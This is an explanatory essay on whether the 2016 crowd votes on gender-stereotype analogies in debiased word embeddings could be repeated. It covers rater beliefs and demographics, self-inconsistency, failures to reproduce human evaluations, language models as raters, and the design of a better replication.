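The project uses examples and scores to evaluate the debiased embedding, and it gives no percentage. The 2016 votes would not have been enough to calculate one, because those workers never saw heroine:villain. The project therefore supports the claim that debiasing pushes stereotypical pairs down the ranking, but it doesn't test the fall from 19% to 6%.

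Ellis and colleagues also thought ten raters per pair were too few. They pointed out that deciding whether an analogy is biased takes some nuance, which a vote on an undefined "stereotype" may not capture. They suspected that the vocabulary of about 26,000 words was too small as well, since a larger one might produce less stereotypical pairs. Nissim and colleagues' experiments with "doctor" partly support this, where a larger vocabulary replaced "midwife" with "gynecologist".

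No published study seems to have had new raters judge the 2016 pairs, although a small one could easily have gone unnoticed. The nearest studies collected different kinds of ratings. For *On Debiasing Text Embeddings Through Context Injection* (2024), ten volunteers rated single words on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 meant closest to the group that suffers discrimination, such as women. They gave their personal opinions and knew how the researchers would use them. The 2016 workers judged pairs of words and reported what society believes, so agreement between the two groups would tell us little about whether the original votes were repeatable.

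### The two rounds of votes in 2016

The closest thing to a repeat comes from Bolukbasi and colleagues themselves, who collected votes for their workshop paper and again for the full one. The workshop paper gives votes for only 40 pairs, but six of them are also on the later list:

| Pair | Stereotype votes, workshop paper | Stereotype votes, full paper |
|---|---|---|
| nurse:surgeon | 10 | 9 |
| sewing:carpentry | 10 | 9 |
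| interior designer:architect | 10 | 8 |
| nanny:chauffeur | 10 | 8 |
| ladies:gentlemen | 0 | 0 |
| matriarch:patriarch | 0 | 1 |

None of the six changes its label. The four stereotypes fell from 10 votes to an average of 8.5, but we should expect some fall. The workshop paper lists only pairs with ten votes or none, and a pair with ten can't go up. If every level of support were equally likely beforehand, a pair with ten votes out of ten would get about 9.2 on average from the next ten workers:

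$$10 \times \frac{10 + 1}{10 + 2} \approx 9.2$$

With only four pairs, the difference between 9.2 and 8.5 means very little.

This result is encouraging, but the test was easy. The same researchers ran both rounds on the same marketplace in the same year, and some workers may have voted in both. The six pairs are also all extreme cases, so we learn nothing from them about pairs like hairdresser:barber, which got five votes and where one worker's answer can decide the label.

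### Would other people vote the same way?

The 2016 researchers limited their raters to one country, but people in the same country still disagree about sexism and racism. Two later experiments looked at which people notice sexism or racism.

For *Investigating User Perception of Gender Bias in Image Search*, Otterbacher, Checco and colleagues (2018) recruited 281 crowd workers, about a third each from the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Workers looked at grids of nine pictures and suggested keywords to describe them. They then learned that the pictures came from an image search, saw the real query, and rated how objective the results were from 1 to 7.

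The queries "smart person" and "aggressive person" had returned mostly men, and "warm person" and "anxious person" mostly women. "Hot air balloon" served as a neutral comparison. At the end, workers filled in the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory, a 22-item questionnaire that measures hostile sexism, which is antipathy towards women, and benevolent sexism, a favourable view of women that still confines them to traditional roles.

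For each result, most workers didn't object. Of the 280 workers in the analysis, 92 rated the pictures for "warm person" as not objective, 70 did so for "smart person", 60 for "anxious person" and 59 for "aggressive person". Even for the balloon pictures, 28 workers did so.

Workers who scored higher on benevolent sexism were less likely to object to the results for "smart person" and "warm person". For "smart person", the coefficient was −0.773, so each extra point on the scale cut the odds of objecting by about half. Benevolent sexism had no significant effect for "aggressive person" or "anxious person", and hostile sexism had no significant effect for any query. The evidence for the paper's general conclusion, that more sexist people are less likely to recognise gender bias in image search, therefore comes from one of the two attitudes and two of the four gendered queries.

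A worker's country made no significant difference to their votes once the statistical model included sexism, age, gender and experience. But average sexism scores differed by country, with India highest and the United Kingdom lowest, so a crowd from another country could still vote differently.

The effect on a pair like nurse:surgeon is harder to predict. Otterbacher and colleagues also found that workers who correctly guessed the queries "smart person" and "warm person" scored higher on average for both kinds of sexism. Someone who thinks of women as warm may be quick to connect the word with pictures of women and still see nothing wrong with the results. The 2016 form asked whether an analogy was a stereotype, which a worker could have read as asking either whether it reflected a common belief or whether they objected to that belief. Sexist attitudes might raise the number of stereotype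 votes under the first reading and lower it under the second.

Beliefs had larger effects in a study of racism. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 US-based workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rate the same 15 social media posts for how offensive and how racist they were. The workers also answered questions about their politics and beliefs, including items from an established scale of racist attitudes.

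Five of the posts expressed prejudice against Black people. Workers who scored higher on the racism scale rated these posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.574. Workers who considered hate speech harmful rated the posts as more racist (0.528), and conservatives rated them as less racist than liberals did (−0.441).

Women gave higher racism ratings than men, but only by about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.341). With roughly equal numbers of women and men, we can convert that into a correlation:

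$$r \approx \frac{d}{\sqrt{d^2 + 4}} = \frac{0.341}{\sqrt{0.341^2 + 4}} \approx 0.17$$

Squaring the correlations shows that gender accounts for about 3% of the variation between workers, and the racism scale for about 33%. If the ratings of gender analogies behaved similarly, knowing what the 2016 workers believed about women and men would help more than knowing how many of them were women.

The pattern also held in a second study, which was closer to an ordinary rating task. In it, 173 workers rated 571 posts, and each post was judged by two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black workers. Workers who scored higher on racist beliefs tended to give the anti-Black posts lower ratings.

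Sap and colleagues deliberately asked for workers' own perceptions, while the 2016 form asked about stereotypes. People who disagree about whether a remark is racist may still agree that a stereotype exists. Workers' beliefs could therefore affect the analogy votes much less.

Later research is mixed on whether raters' demographics affect their ratings. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) examined posts whose toxicity or hate speech ratings were polarised. Raters' ethnicity helped to explain the split in all but one of the datasets, and gender was also a consistent factor, but the effect of age varied. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) cites studies that disagree about whether demographics matter, including one that found minimal differences by gender. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that group identity influences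 ratings of socially charged material but doesn't consistently explain differences on tasks such as judging how similar two words are.

Ratings of gender analogies depend partly on what the words mean and partly on who rates them. Whether queen:king is a good analogy is mostly a matter of word meanings, so a new crowd would very probably agree with the old one. Ratings of feminism:conservatism seem much more likely to vary with the crowd.

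Even a moderate difference between groups could change the label of a pair. Suppose that 70% of women and 50% of men would call some pair a stereotype. The chance that it gets six or more votes depends on which ten people turn up:

| Raters | Chance of six or more votes |
|---|---|
| ten women | 85% |
| five women and five men | 64% |
| ten men | 38% |

The 2016 paper doesn't report the workers' gender, so a new team couldn't match the mix even if it wanted to.

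### Noise or a real difference of opinion

When a pair gets five votes out of ten, the workers may be making errors on a question with one correct answer, in which case averaging more votes helps. But they may really see the pair differently. Then averaging more votes only measures the split more precisely, and a majority label hides it.

*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a paper on how automated moderation handles reclaimed slurs, takes the second view, citing research that treats disagreement as a product of people's social position rather than as noise. This describes some disputes about offensive language well, but it can't explain all of the 2016 votes. Seven workers called ma:na a gender stereotype, and it is hard to see how their social position could account for that.

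People also disagree with themselves. *Beyond Consensus* cites a 2025 study by Abercrombie and colleagues, who found that raters gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Suppose that this rate applied to yes/no votes on analogies, and that each worker had a settled opinion but gave the wrong answer with probability e. Two answers from the same worker differ when exactly one of them is wrong:

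$$2e(1 - e) = 0.25 \quad\Rightarrow\quad e \approx 0.15$$

A pair that every worker considered a stereotype would then average 8.5 votes instead of ten. The four unanimous pairs also averaged 8.5 in the second round, but four pairs are far too few to confirm the estimate.

In 2016, two workers judging whether the same pair was a stereotype disagreed 25% of the time. If a worker asked twice about the same pair would have changed their answer just as often, inconsistency alone could explain the disagreement. Workers were probably more consistent than that, because the list includes dozens of easy pairs like aunt:uncle, on which few people would change their minds. But we can't treat disagreement between workers as evidence of different views until we know how consistent each worker is.

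New votes from new people would not solve this. Imagine one pair about which everybody is unsure and answers at random, and another that half the population firmly considers a stereotype and half firmly doesn't. If ten randomly chosen people vote on each pair, the chance of getting k stereotype votes is the same for both:

$$P(k) = \binom{10}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10}$$

The two pairs will get similar vote totals from every new crowd, so researchers have to ask the same people again to tell them apart. Workers who answered at random would contradict themselves half the time, while workers with firm views would not. Records of each worker's votes would also help, because firm views should show up across related pairs. For example, someone who considers feminism:conservatism a stereotype might well say the same about feminist:liberal.

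Bolukbasi and colleagues also ranked pairs by their number of votes, which preserves more information than a majority label. But the count doesn't show whether the four workers who called lovely:brilliant a stereotype were all women, all under 30 or all rushing through the task.

### Why old ratings are hard to repeat

The missing details about the 2016 workers are typical of research on language technology. In *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (2023), Belz, Thomson and colleagues set out to learn what makes human evaluations repeatable by having several laboratories rerun existing ones. Malvina Nissim, who co-wrote the critique of the doctor analogy, was on the team.

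They searched papers from 2018 to 2022 in two leading publications in the field and found 177 candidates. After they removed unsuitable studies, including any that would require paying raters more than $2,000, 116 remained. Fewer than 5% of these could be repeated using only public information. The number of participants was unclear in 59 of them, and the kind of people who took part was unclear in 37.

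The team then wrote to the researchers behind all 116 papers. They got replies for 39% of the papers, and only 20 authors could supply enough information to continue. Many of the others had left the job, often a graduate student position, and nobody had kept the files. The team ended up with complete details for 20 experiments, which came from 15 (13%) of the 116 papers.

They chose six of these experiments to repeat, found flaws, errors or bugs in five, and then gave up on the original plan. Copying a flawed experiment exactly may only reproduce the flaw, while correcting it means running a different experiment.

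A team repeating the analogy ratings would have more information than is available for most studies, because Bolukbasi and colleagues published the form, nearly all the pairs and the vote totals. But the published form has a duplicated heading, and it is unclear whether the original workers saw it. If they did, a faithful repeat would have to confuse the new workers in the same way. If they saw a corrected form, the new team couldn't reproduce it, because nobody outside the original team knows what it looked like.

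As a compromise, Belz and colleagues decided to standardise an old experiment, correct its mistakes, and run the new version in two different laboratories. They could then check whether the two new studies agree with each other, without having to copy the original exactly. For the analogies, this would show whether crowd votes on gender stereotypes are repeatable in general, but not whether the 19% was right in 2016.

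### Language models as workers and as raters

A repeat would also face a problem the 2016 researchers didn't have, because crowd workers can now paste the form into a language model and copy out the answers. Ten such votes might agree almost perfectly because they came from one or two models instead of ten people, so high agreement between raters would no longer be reassuring.

The study needs human raters to measure how widely people share a belief, because running one model ten times would only measure how consistent that model is. A model would be cheaper than crowd workers and could rate all 150 pairs in minutes, and researchers could run it again with the same settings.

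Agreement between a model and the 2016 votes would also be hard to interpret. The vote table has been online since 2016, so a model may have seen it in training. Even if it hasn't, it learned about nurses and surgeons from large amounts of text, much as the embedding did, so using it as the judge would partly mean checking one summary of human writing against another. New pairs such as heroine:villain would avoid memorised answers, but researchers would still need people to rate those pairs to find out how well the model rates them.

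### Designing a better repeat

Most of the changes needed to make the study repeatable would take little extra work. The researchers would publish the exact vocabulary and extend the ranked list well beyond 150 pairs, so that readers could see whether pairs like midwife:doctor only narrowly made the cutoff. They would define "stereotype" on the form and say whether workers should report what society believes or what they personally find objectionable. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a review of 284 papers in which people evaluated long computer-generated texts, found that the qualities raters judged varied greatly from study to study, so studies that use the same label may still be asking raters different questions.

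The form should also avoid hinting at the expected answers. Otterbacher and colleagues told workers the purpose of their experiment only after the workers had described the pictures. A new analogy study could use examples unrelated to jobs or gender, or show the original examples to only half the workers and measure the difference in ratings. Workers should rate pairs from the original and debiased embeddings in one shuffled list, without knowing which embedding each pair came from.

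More raters would help with pairs on which workers are closely divided. If 60% of all eligible workers consider a pair a stereotype, more than half of a group of ten raters will agree only 63% of the time. That rises to about 90% with fifty raters and about 97% with a hundred. Collecting a hundred votes on each of 150 pairs would take 15,000 judgements. At ten cents each, they would cost $1,500, less than the limit Belz and colleagues set for their own repeats.

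The researchers would have to publish every answer with an anonymous code for the worker and the worker's gender, age, country and score on a short questionnaire about sexism. They should also ask some questions twice, in separate sessions, so that workers are less likely to remember their first answer. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in several Arabic dialects, did this by including one comment from an earlier batch in each session from the fourth batch on. Its raters shared the dialect and cultural background of the comments they judged, but there were only three per dialect, which is too few to show how opinion divides within a community.

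Belz and colleagues recommend recording all these details in a standard datasheet, so that a later team doesn't have to rely on a former graduate student who may no longer have the files. Even with a datasheet, any new crowd will differ from the old one in ways that nobody can fully measure, because Mechanical Turk has closed.

Stereotypes may also have changed in ten years, so a lower count of stereotypical pairs could mean that the first vote was unreliable or that fewer people now associate nursing with women. Pairs like queen:king offer a partial check because their meaning hasn't changed. If the new workers agree with the old ones about these pairs but not about nurse:surgeon, a faulty form or careless voting is less likely to explain the difference. To separate a change in beliefs from a difference between the two crowds, researchers could compare older and younger workers or ask the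 new crowd again in a few years.
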